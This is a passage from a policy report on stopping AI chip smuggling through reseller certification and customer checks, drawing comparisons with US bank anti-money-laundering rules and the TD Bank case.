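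The draft counts "items" under an export classification for computers and components that contain controlled chips. If a complete server is one item, an order for 64 eight-chip servers would fall below the threshold even though it contains 512 chips. BIS could avoid this by counting chips instead of items.

Other proposals target the chips, individual sales or people who know about smuggling. An earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, recommended a chip registry, stricter customer checks by exporters and programmes to verify end users in Southeast Asia. The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for certain chips, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). A June 2026 House amendment would let the Commerce Department require reports to BIS when chips' security features fail to confirm what they should (U.S.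 House of Representatives, 2026). On 20 May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*. These measures could expose a dishonest reseller, but they do not screen resellers before they start trading.

### What a full scheme must settle

Combining the two think-tank proposals with the five-step customer check gives a set of duties along these lines:

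| Question | A workable rule |
|---|---|
| Who needs a certificate? | Chip designers, server makers, distributors and resellers, including those abroad |
| From what order size? | Basic identity and ownership checks on every buyer; full checks above 100 chips in three months |
| What does the seller check before the sale? | Identity, beneficial owner, source of the money, end use, and power and space at the site |
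| What does it check after delivery? | That the chips are on site within a month, and again at set intervals |
| What does it record? | Serial numbers, waybills, the evidence for each check and the reason for approving the sale |
| What does it report? | Every transfer, missing shipments, suspicious orders and refusals |
| How long does a certificate last? | One year, with training and a fresh review before renewal |
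| How does a seller lose it? | Suspension for poor checks; revocation for repeated neglect or deliberate evasion |

The order size is the hardest of these to choose. CNAS estimates from news reports that Chinese vendors of controlled chips each sold about 200 a year on average, or 50 a quarter. A threshold of 100 chips in three months would miss a vendor of that size even if it bought everything from one seller. Smugglers can also split their orders, as Harithas describes. Someone who wanted 512 chips could buy 64 from each of eight resellers, none of which would see anything unusual. BIS could add up these purchases only if sellers also reported small transfers and named the beneficial owner as well as the shell company. That would require more paperwork than Grunewald and Fist propose.

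A suspicious order report is a notice to the authorities that an order looks unusual in size, pattern or customer. Sellers would also report the orders they refused. BIS would have to be careful with this information, because if it told every seller about every refusal, an honest start-up refused by one overcautious reseller might be unable to buy from anyone.

The threat of losing a certificate would be serious for a reseller that sells little besides AI servers, but much less so for Nvidia, because BIS could not suspend the company without halting most of the American AI chip trade. For the largest sellers, BIS would need penalties it was willing to use, such as fines or a suspension of sales to one region. The owner of a small reseller that has lost its certificate can register a new company the following week, so BIS would have to check who owns and runs each applicant, just as the applicant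 would check its customers.

BIS already keeps lists of approved chip designers and packaging firms under the foundry rule, and companies must apply to be listed (Bureau of Industry and Security, April 2026). A list of Nvidia's official sellers might be manageable. In Japan, where Nvidia has its largest sales presence in the Asia-Pacific region, Harithas counted five official distributors, three authorised server makers and ten authorised resellers. The smaller dealers that buy surplus stock from these sellers would be harder to find.

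### The chain rule

Certification would achieve little if certified sellers could supply uncertified dealers. Under a chain rule, a certified seller could sell only to another certified seller or to a verified end user, meaning a buyer that has passed the full checks and will run the chips itself. For example, Nvidia could supply a certified server maker, which could supply a certified distributor, and so on down to the verified cloud company that installs the machines. In each sale before the last, the seller would mainly need to confirm that the buyer's certificate was valid and that the order was plausible for the buyer's size.

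This would make purchases for stock much safer, because a distributor with no end user yet could resell the chips only to another certified seller or to a buyer that had passed the full checks. The rule would also have to cover used equipment, so a cloud company replacing its servers after three years would sell the old ones through a certified dealer or to a verified end user.

The drawback is that the hardest check falls to whoever makes the last sale, often a small reseller with a strong interest in closing the deal. For large orders, BIS could require the server maker to repeat the end-user check before shipping. The same forged lease could fool both companies, but the server maker would have less to lose by turning the customer away.

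US export law also covers re-exports and transfers abroad, so BIS could bind foreign distributors by making a certificate a condition of a licence or licence exemption. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur would then violate US law by selling to an uncertified dealer in the same city. BIS finds it harder to punish a company with no US presence, as CNAS points out, but it can add the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from lawful suppliers. BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list in November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

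The chain rule could be harder to apply inside the United States, where BIS would probably need new authority from Congress to forbid a purely domestic sale.

### Malaysia and Singapore

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring anyone who exports or transships US-made AI chips to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. The rule covers chips that leave the country openly, but it does not show who holds the chips inside Malaysia. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Malaysia has asked Washington for the importers' names (AsiaOne, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Certified sellers' reports would supply this information if BIS agreed to share it. The information would also help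 with the review of past shipments that a deputy minister announced in November (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

Malaysia might object to other parts of the scheme. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts the November rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He may not want the US government to decide which Malaysian dealers can trade.

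Singapore's government said in 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to take account of them. That year, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case over AI servers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore was reviewing the new American rule in November 2026.

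The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. Harithas would rather train customs officials in transit countries and set up regional units, each with two to four American specialists working alongside local staff, because customs agencies there exist to collect revenue and keep trade moving, and many cannot afford good scanners or screening software. Help seems more likely than penalties to win cooperation, although a government that profits from the chip trade may want more than training in return.

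### Approving the buyer instead

Through its Validated End User (VEU) programme, BIS also approves named buyers abroad, which can then receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In 2024, BIS opened a branch of the programme to approve data centres in advance.

Buyers can lose the status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew it from companies in China through its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, which took effect on 31 December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security's order closing Validated End-User programme* describes the order as ending the programme for foreign-owned chip factories there. BIS removed a whole category of companies, so a company can evidently lose its status through a change of policy, whatever its own record. A certified seller would face the same risk, and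 might hesitate to spend heavily on compliance if it expected the next administration to abolish the scheme.

When officials approve buyers, they deal directly with the company that will hold the chips. This suits large data centres that can wait for a decision and open their sites to inspectors, but a start-up with one urgent order may never apply. Certifying sellers also covers such start-ups, though it leaves much of the judgement to the seller, which is paid only if it approves the sale.

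A front company with a real business could deceive both officials and sellers. In one of the two smuggling routes that CNAS models, a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys chips openly and diverts between 40% and 99% of them. The rest stay in place and serve real customers. An inspector would find a working data centre and would have to count the machines to notice anything wrong.

The two approaches work well together. A buyer with VEU status could count as a verified end user under the chain rule, so the seller would only have to confirm that the order and delivery address matched the approval. Sellers would do the full checks on all other buyers.

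### One order from start to finish

Suppose a nine-month-old Malaysian cloud company orders 64 eight-chip servers from a certified reseller in Singapore. At $50,000 a chip, the 512 chips cost about $25.6 million. The company says it will install them in a data centre in Johor and rent them to local businesses. This is plausible, since Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), but a smuggler would give the same explanation.

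The order is well above 100 chips, so the reseller must do the full checks. It gets the buyer's registration record directly from the Malaysian companies register and confirms that the person placing the order has authority to do so. The buyer's age is a red flag, because a nine-month-old company cannot have bought chips before October 2022. The buyer also has no past accounts from which the reseller could tell how it can afford $25.6 million. The reseller asks where the money is coming from and learns that a Hong Kong company will pay a 40% deposit, or $10.24 million.

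The reseller must now find out who owns the Hong Kong company and why it is paying. The Malaysian register lists a local director as the holder of all the buyer's shares, but the director could be holding them for someone else. The reseller interviews the director, asks who chose the equipment, and reads the loan agreement to see who would control the servers if the buyer defaulted. If the Hong Kong company is the buyer's real parent, the sale needs a licence under the headquarters rule of 2023. An American parent would exempt the buyer from the new licence requirement for Malaysia, so a front company might use a Delaware holding company as its parent. The reseller should be suspicious of a parent with no staff or business of its own.

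Next the reseller checks the site. The servers use ten kilowatts each, so together they need 640 kilowatts, not counting cooling. The reseller phones the data centre, using a number it found itself, and asks whether the buyer has reserved that much power. It also asks the buyer about its tenants. If each of the 512 chips had more than about 23,400 units of processing performance, together they would exceed the November limit of 12 million, and renting the whole installation to a Chinese company would require a separate licence for remote access. Weaker chips would stay under the limit unless the buyer linked them to another site.

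Because the buyer has no American parent, it needs a licence to receive the servers, and the reseller applies to BIS for one. BIS still decides whether to grant the licence, but certification gives it a file that follows a known standard, from a seller it can suspend if the file was prepared carelessly. If the reseller cannot make sense of the Hong Kong payment, it refuses the order and sends BIS a suspicious order report, so that BIS already has the names of the people involved when they approach another reseller.

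Suppose instead that there is a good explanation and BIS grants the licence. The buyer names a preapproved logistics firm, and the waybill records the servers, their destination and the route. If the reseller transfers the servers on 10 March, it must notify BIS of the new owner and location by 30 April. If the servers do not arrive on time, the logistics firm reports them missing. Within a month of delivery, the reseller obtains proof that all 512 chips are in Johor, either from a visit or from software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal.

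Five months later, the buyer ships 24 of the servers to Shenzhen and keeps 40 running. The 192 chips in the shipped servers cost $9.6 million. If they sell for three times that, the markup Harithas uses as an illustration, the buyer makes $19.2 million before expenses. The chain rule forbids this sale and the notification rule requires a report, but a smuggler will ignore both. The reseller can discover the loss only by checking again, which could show that the site is drawing 240 kilowatts less or that 192 chips no longer confirm their location. The buyer has at most three months to sell the chips and close the company if BIS requires quarterly checks, but could have most of a year if it requires annual ones.

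## How customer checks work in banking

US banks have had to check their customers for decades, mainly under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has strengthened several times. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, writes the detailed rules. Every bank must run a programme against money laundering, the practice of disguising where criminal money came from. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), issued against TD Bank, lists the five required parts: internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent testing and continuing checks on customers.

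### Opening an account

Suppose a company called Northgate, which imports computer equipment, wants an account at a bank in New Jersey. The bank collects the company's legal name, address and taxpayer number and confirms them using documents, such as the certificate of incorporation, or independent databases. It also checks the names it was given against the government's sanctions lists.

Next, the bank must identify the real people who own or control the company. America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Streamlines Customer Due Diligence Requirements* explains that this requirement comes from a 2016 FinCEN rule, which took effect in 2018. The rule's ownership test covers anyone who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or through other companies. Its control test covers one person with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive, even if that person owns no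 shares.

Suppose Ana owns 40% of Northgate and a holding company owns the other 60%. Ben owns half of the holding company, and Carla and Dev own a quarter each. Ben's indirect stake in Northgate is half of 60%, or 30%, while Carla and Dev have 15% each. The bank must therefore identify Ana, Ben and whoever runs Northgate. If five people owned 20% each, none would reach the threshold, and the bank would have to identify only the manager. The suspended BIS rule on affiliates is stricter in this respect, because it adds together the stakes of all listed owners.

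When a company names its owners, the bank must verify their identities, usually from a passport or driving licence. But it can generally take the company's word that these people are the owners, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on this. A criminal who puts the shares in a cousin's name may therefore go undetected. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's general guidance for exporters has the same weakness.

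The bank then rates the risk. It asks what Northgate does, which countries it deals with and how much money it expects to move. Northgate's manager estimates $200,000 a month in wire transfers, mostly to suppliers in Taiwan. Some types of business get a high rating automatically. TD Bank, for instance, put precious-metals dealers, weapons brokers and foreign casinos in its top tier. If the rating is high, the bank carries out enhanced checks. It may ask for financial statements and evidence of where the money comes from, and it reviews the account more often.

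A customer's estimate of its future activity is one of the most useful things a bank collects, because the bank can compare it with what the customer later does. One group of TD customers said its wire transfers would not exceed $25,000 and its annual sales would not exceed $1 million, then moved more than $1 billion through the bank in about nine months. TD reported this only after several inquiries from law enforcement.

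### From a payment to a report

Once the account is open, software checks its payments against a set of rules called scenarios. One scenario might cover large cash deposits, and another might cover money that leaves an account soon after it arrives. When a payment matches a scenario, the software generates an alert, and an analyst decides whether to investigate.

In its seventh month, Northgate receives $3 million, 15 times its expected monthly total, from a Hong Kong company it has never mentioned to the bank. It sends the money to Malaysia the same day. The analyst looks for an explanation, and a signed order for servers with matching shipping papers might be enough. If the analyst finds no reasonable explanation, the bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, generally within 30 days of first detecting the facts.

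The duty to report applies to transactions of $5,000 or more that the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" involve criminal money, are designed to evade the reporting rules, or make no sense for the customer. Attempted transactions count too, so a bank that turns away a suspicious payment may still have to report it. The bank must not tell Northgate about the report. It does not have to close the account, and FinCEN encourages banks to consider closer monitoring or restrictions instead.

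Under a separate rule, a bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days, even if it suspects nothing. It must also report smaller cash transactions that together exceed $10,000. The report must name the person making the transaction as well as the account holder.

### Officers, examiners and penalties

Each bank must appoint an officer to run its compliance programme day to day, and its board must give that officer enough authority, independence and money to do the job. Staff need training that suits their work, since a cashier and an investigator see different warning signs. Auditors who do not run the programme must test it. Banks generally keep the required records for five years so that investigators can reconstruct old transactions. Federal law also protects banks and their employees from civil lawsuits over the suspicious activity they report.

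Government examiners regularly review how banks check their customers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks such as TD. Its examiners can read a bank's files, order it to correct weaknesses and bring enforcement cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no comparable routine for chip sellers.

In 2024, the maximum civil penalty for wilfully failing to maintain a programme was $69,733 a day. FinCEN can prove wilfulness by showing that a bank acted with reckless disregard or wilful blindness. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024) describes a rarely used provision that allows criminal fines of up to $500,000 for each day without a proper programme.

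Other countries have similar systems because they follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets policy against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its recommendations cover customer checks, beneficial ownership, record-keeping and suspicious transaction reports. They are not legally binding, but governments evaluate one another against them, and FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere often treat payments involving those countries as riskier, which gives their governments a commercial reason to improve. Chip sellers have no equivalent international standard. Singapore's own law requires banks there to check their customers, whereas the chip controls are American law.

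### What FinCEN changed in 2025 and 2026

The largest change is that US companies no longer have to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN's register. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to do so. FinCEN exempted US companies through an interim rule in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. FinCEN also plans to delete the information US persons had already reported, according to the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the exemption. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* summarises their argument that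 FinCEN had in effect rewritten the law.

The bank must still ask Northgate about its owners, but because of the exemption, the government has no register to check the answer against. Because of the same gap, BIS would have to collect ownership information itself or get it from certified chip sellers to find out who was behind a Delaware parent company like the one in the earlier example.

FinCEN has also reduced how often banks must identify and verify a company's owners. Until February 2026, they had to do so each time the company opened a new account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) lists the three occasions that remain: when the customer opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures otherwise require it. Banks had wanted this change since the 2016 rule took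 effect, according to Mintz's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (2026).

In November 2026, FinCEN proposed adding this relief to the rule. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that the proposal would also specify what information banks must collect about each owner and state that they can ask for more. The same month, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports.

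A broader proposal from April 2026 would let banks move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas. It would also require bank regulators to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions over a bank's programme (FinCEN, 2026). In July, the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules that would have its examiners concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

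Large penalties have continued. American Express was fined $350 million for allegedly failing to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. Bank of America agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the Treasury. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* treats the settlement as a warning about poorly supervised monitoring software.

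### What TD Bank left unmonitored

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to break the Bank Secrecy Act and launder money. The best account of the case is the Justice Department's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true. FinCEN's order adds a lot, but TD neither admitted nor denied the parts that go beyond its plea.

TD had a compliance officer, written policies and monitoring software. But from about 2011 the software did not monitor most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries wages and bill payments between US banks. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD failed to monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which was 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value.

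Most of these payments were presumably ordinary wages and bills. The three laundering networks that prosecutors described moved about $671 million through the bank, some of it in cash, which is a tiny fraction of the $18.3 trillion. Nobody knows how much other criminal money a working system would have found.

The monitoring that TD did carry out was also out of date. It added no new scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, and it removed at least nine. In 2017 it began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and three years later it added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These produced an alert only if a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But Zelle customers could not move more than $10,000 in 30 days, so it was almost impossible for their Zelle payments to trigger an alert.

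In September 2019, staff told a committee of senior executives that the bank had never rated 1.6 million customers for risk. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. According to FinCEN, the committee recommended against any special effort to rate them, partly because it would compete with other projects.

### What TD's staff knew

In 2012, the bank's compliance staff proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments, but an executive refused. Other employees raised the same gap in 2019 and 2020, also without success. In October 2021, a compliance manager replied "Easy target" when a colleague asked what "the bad guys" thought of the bank.

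Branch staff saw one of the launderers in person. Da Ying Sze, known to them as David, moved about $474 million through TD between 2018 and 2021, mostly by depositing cash in other people's accounts. On 21 July 2020 he made a $372,000 cash transaction at a Manhattan branch while the account holder sat in the background, then made another for $290,000 at a second branch the same day. He also gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank filed 564 cash reports, covering $413 million, that did not name him as the person making the transaction.

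Some branch employees did send warnings to the compliance department. Its staff were short of time, and in August 2020 a manager approved a procedure for telling branches they did not need to send more warnings about certain customers, including Sze's network. Several employees took this to mean the bank accepted the activity. The officer responsible for compliance also received regular reports that singled out companies linked to Sze. She said she had not read them carefully because she wrongly assumed other executives received them too.

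A second network used at least five shell companies with the same account signatories to move about $123 million. TD had switched off its scenario for large business cash deposits in 2011, supposedly for adjustment, and did not restore it for more than a decade. If it had been running, it would have generated about 161 alerts on the network's main account. TD did not report the network until after law enforcement contacted the bank in April 2022, 13 months after the accounts opened.

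In the third scheme, launderers paid money into US accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Five employees helped, often for bribes of $50 to $2,500 an account, and some of them opened accounts for people who were not present. In 2019, a team of analysts described the pattern to senior compliance executives and recommended looking for corrupt insiders. TD adopted none of the team's recommendations over the next 18 months. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

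The common cause was TD's policy, which it called the "flat cost paradigm", that each department should keep its budget flat from year to year. TD spent less on US compliance in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. The global head of compliance and the US officer both listed staying within this policy as an achievement in their annual self-assessments.

### What the examiners knew

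Regulators had warned TD long before the plea. In 2013, the OCC and FinCEN fined TD $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a fraud in Florida. The OCC also told the bank to develop procedures for adding new scenarios. In 2015, the OCC told the bank to improve its monitoring of high-risk customers, and in 2018 it criticised delays in the bank's technology projects.

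TD gave examiners misleading answers. In 2017, 2018 and 2019, compliance leaders told the OCC that new scenarios for high-risk customers were in development. Executives had already paused the project twice, and the bank never introduced those scenarios. In July 2021, TD told the OCC that it was monitoring Zelle, referring to the two scenarios that could hardly ever produce an alert.

The examiners knew for years that TD's monitoring was weak, but they apparently did not know how much the software left out. FinCEN found that TD had never tested which types of payment its system covered, and that its auditors had sometimes confirmed that a control existed without checking whether anyone used it. If an examiner had picked 100 payments at random and asked to see how the software treated each one, they would probably have found the gap within a day.

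When a regulator discovered the gap, TD said it had historically rated ACH payments as low-risk, but it later could not find any documents to support this. The episode is a reason to be cautious about FinCEN's plan to give banks more freedom to set priorities, because a bank can call a category low-risk just to avoid the cost of monitoring it.

### The penalty of about $3 billion

Four agencies punished TD at the same time. Their announced penalties add up to $3.76 billion, but they counted some of the bank's payments to one agency toward what it owed another. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) and FinCEN's order list these credits, which reduce the total to about $3.09 billion.

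| Agency | Announced ($ million) | After credits ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 1,887 | 1,763 |
| FinCEN | 1,300 | 757 |
| OCC | 450 | 450 |
| Federal Reserve | 123.5 | 123.5 |
| Total | 3,760 | 3,094 |

The Justice Department's share consists of a $1.43 billion fine and a $452 million forfeiture. The fine includes a 20% reduction for partial cooperation. Without the reduction, it would have been about $1.79 billion, or $500,000 a day for nearly 3,600 days. The plea covers about that many days, from January 2014 to October 2023.

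The OCC (2024) also capped TD's US banks at their September 2024 size. If the banks miss the deadlines for fixing their programme, the OCC can make them shrink by up to 7% a year. TD must also accept outside monitors, for three years under its plea and four under its agreement with FinCEN, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

The repairs and prosecutions continue. *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the work remained essential for the bank. *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (Ni, 2026) reports that courts have sentenced two more former employees to prison for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through TD accounts. *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that a former employee in Florida pleaded guilty to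 laundering about $4.8 million.

### What carries over to chip sales

A chip seller can copy most of what a bank does before opening an account, including recording what the customer expects to do. A 25% ownership threshold would be a reasonable starting point, though BIS might want a lower one for chips, or a rule that adds together the stakes of owners from embargoed countries.

The two kinds of bank report also have close counterparts in chip sales. CNAS's proposed notice for transfers of more than 100 items resembles a cash report, since it depends on size alone. A suspicious order report, like a suspicious activity report, requires judgement. Congress would probably need to give sellers the legal protection that banks have, because a reseller that feared a lawsuit from a rejected customer would have a reason not to report.

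BIS could hardly suspend Nvidia, just as the OCC would have been reluctant to close a bank with more than 10 million customers. But it could use the growth cap to limit a large seller's exports to the previous year's level until the seller corrected its checks. A small reseller is a harder case because, in a firm of five people, the compliance officer it names may also earn commission on the sale.

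Monitoring customers' transactions works poorly for chip sellers compared with banks. Northgate's $3 million transfer looked suspicious because the bank had six months of payments to compare it with. A chip seller may receive only one order from a buyer. Large cloud companies order repeatedly, so their suppliers can look for changes, but a front company can buy from a different reseller each time.

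A bank can also limit harm even when it acts late. TD took nearly four months on average to close accounts it had decided to drop, and $5.16 billion moved through them in the meantime, but it could have frozen them at any point. A chip seller cannot freeze a server it has delivered, so it needs to do more of its checking before the sale.

A chip seller has more time to check each sale than a bank has to check each payment, because there are far fewer sales. If every order were the size of the 512-chip, $25.6 million order described earlier, about 8,400 orders would account for all of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. A seller can send someone to inspect a data centre before a sale that large, but a bank could not make such visits for billions of payments.

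After the sale, the buyer's bank may see more than the seller does. In the earlier example, the Malaysian company would receive $28.8 million from its secret sale to Shenzhen, and a bank that received the money would have grounds to ask what the payment was for. But a Malaysian bank reports its suspicions to the Malaysian authorities, so BIS would learn of the payment only if those authorities told it.

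## What customer checks in banking cost and what they catch

Researchers know roughly what banks spend on customer checks, but they know much less about how much crime the checks prevent.

### What eleven banks spent

The best cost figures are in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Using data from 11 banks and credit unions, the report estimates what each spent in 2018 on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. The estimates include staff time, software and outside contractors, but not office space, fines or screening against sanctions lists.

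The totals ranged from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at one of the two largest banks. That was between 0.4% and 2.4% of operating expenses, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020). The three smallest institutions spent about 2% on average, and the three largest about 0.6%. Five of the 11 show how much the cost of individual tasks varied:

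| Institution (total assets) | Cost of checks per new account | Suspicious activity reports filed | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large bank (over $100 billion) | $44 | 3,712 | $1,325 |
| Very large bank ($51–100 billion) | $6 | 6,757 | $499 |
| Large community bank ($401–500 million) | $5 | 51 | $309 |
| Small community bank ($101–200 million) | $18 | 2 | $17,773 |
| Small credit union ($50 million or less) | $8 | 1 | $887 |

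Staff needed about 30 minutes to check a new personal customer. Checking a business took more than an hour because they often had to identify its owners. The small community bank's two reports concerned possible fraud involving older customers, and each took about 80 hours. Most of the large community bank's reports were about people who had split up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and these took less than two hours each.

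Banks spend far more looking for suspicious activity than reporting it. Monitoring and investigation made up about 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, while completing and filing the reports made up about 7%. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year, investigated 60 of them and filed nine reports.

GAO's sample is too small to represent all US banks. The auditors also did not assess how good each bank's checks were, so their figures don't show whether the bank that spent $44 on each new account did a better job than the one that spent $6. TD Bank's flat compliance budget shows that low spending can be a sign of neglect.

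There is little newer official evidence. FinCEN reported in April 2026 that deregulation had saved $10 billion, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), but that figure does not measure what banks still spend.

Global estimates are much larger. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) cites a survey by the data company LexisNexis that put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the London think tank RUSI, gives an estimate of over $200 billion for 2023. LexisNexis sells compliance tools to banks, so it has a commercial interest. Its total also covers more than customer checks, and banks struggle to separate the cost of those checks from their other compliance costs. To reach $274 billion, about 13,000 banks would each have to spend $21 million,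 the most that GAO found at any bank in its sample. This comparison is rough, because the biggest international banks probably spend much more than that, but it is a reason not to treat the survey total as a measurement.

### How many reports investigators use

Banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The number of suspicious activity reports has grown about 80-fold since 1996, when it was just over 60,000.

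Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators use. Officials told GAO that it is hard to measure how much bank reports contribute to a case, because investigators also draw on many other sources. The FBI's figures give a rough idea. In fiscal 2025, about 20,000 reports, or 0.4% of the year's total, named people or companies that the FBI was investigating under five of its programmes, including financial crime, terrorism and drugs. The true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out other agencies and investigators also search older reports. But a matching name does not prove that an agent read the report.

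Of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% began with a Bank Secrecy Act report, nearly always a suspicious activity report. The main suspect appeared in at least one Bank Secrecy Act report in 88.6% of the cases, but many of those reports simply recorded large cash transactions, which plenty of honest shopkeepers make too. The 11.7% figure is therefore better evidence that the system finds crimes investigators would otherwise miss, although some of those cases might have come to light in another way.

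Investigators value the reports. GAO surveyed 5,257 staff at six federal agencies and estimated that 72% had used the reports between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new suspects or expand a case. Teams that meet regularly to review suspicious activity reports seized $385.4 million over three years, according to the IRS. In FinCEN's own survey, 91% of users who search the data called it valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

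Banks also have good reasons to report too much. A bank that misses a launderer may face a fine, while an unnecessary report costs little to file once the bank has finished investigating. Each year between 2015 and 2018, examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations. The most common violations concerned cash reports, suspicious activity reports and answers to government information requests, and most were technical. A cautious compliance officer would respond to such citations by filing more reports.

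Judge and Kashyap think the increase could also reflect more fraud or better detection software, and they say the available data are not enough to determine the cause. They cite limited evidence that the volume of reports may now be counterproductive. An investigator can read 100 reports carefully but will skim or skip most of 10,000.

Some of the report volume comes from a threshold that Congress set in 1970 and never adjusted for inflation. FinCEN calculated that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Law enforcement agencies told GAO they were concerned about losing information.

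### Pol's case against the system

The policy researcher Ronald Pol made the best-known attack on these rules in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). According to Pol's figures, which Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes, criminals generate about $3 trillion a year, and the authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, or 0.1%. Compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion, over 100 times the amount recovered. Pol concludes that the rules have almost no effect on criminal finances and that the fault may lie in their basic design rather than in banks' failure to follow them.

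Other estimates of seizures are also very low. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seize and freeze about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, according to FREE Policy Briefs. The highest estimate that Judge and Kashyap cite, from Europol in 2016, is 1.1%. Governments know roughly how much they seize but have to guess how much criminal money exists. Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and the findings cannot be definitive.

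Even an accurate seizure rate would be a poor measure of deterrence. Suppose criminals in one country would launder $100 million a year if banks didn't check their customers. The checks make laundering so difficult that the criminals give up crimes worth $30 million, and the police seize $100,000 of the remaining $70 million. The checks have prevented 30% of the crime, but the seizure rate is only 0.14%. Comparing compliance costs with recoveries has the same flaw, because it leaves out the crimes that the checks prevented.

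But this shows only that the rules could be deterring crime. If they were, launderers would probably charge more, because their work would be harder and riskier. Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive, though they did find evidence that the system helps the authorities pursue criminal enterprises. Judge and Kashyap have no doubt that the rules do something to deter crime compared with having no rules, but they think the system falls far short of what it could achieve.

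Part of the disagreement is about what the anti-money-laundering system is for. Levi (2020) argues in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* that governments never made clear what they wanted it to achieve. The system may satisfy a prosecutor who wants evidence but not a health minister who wants fewer drug deaths.

### What happened when countries tightened their rules

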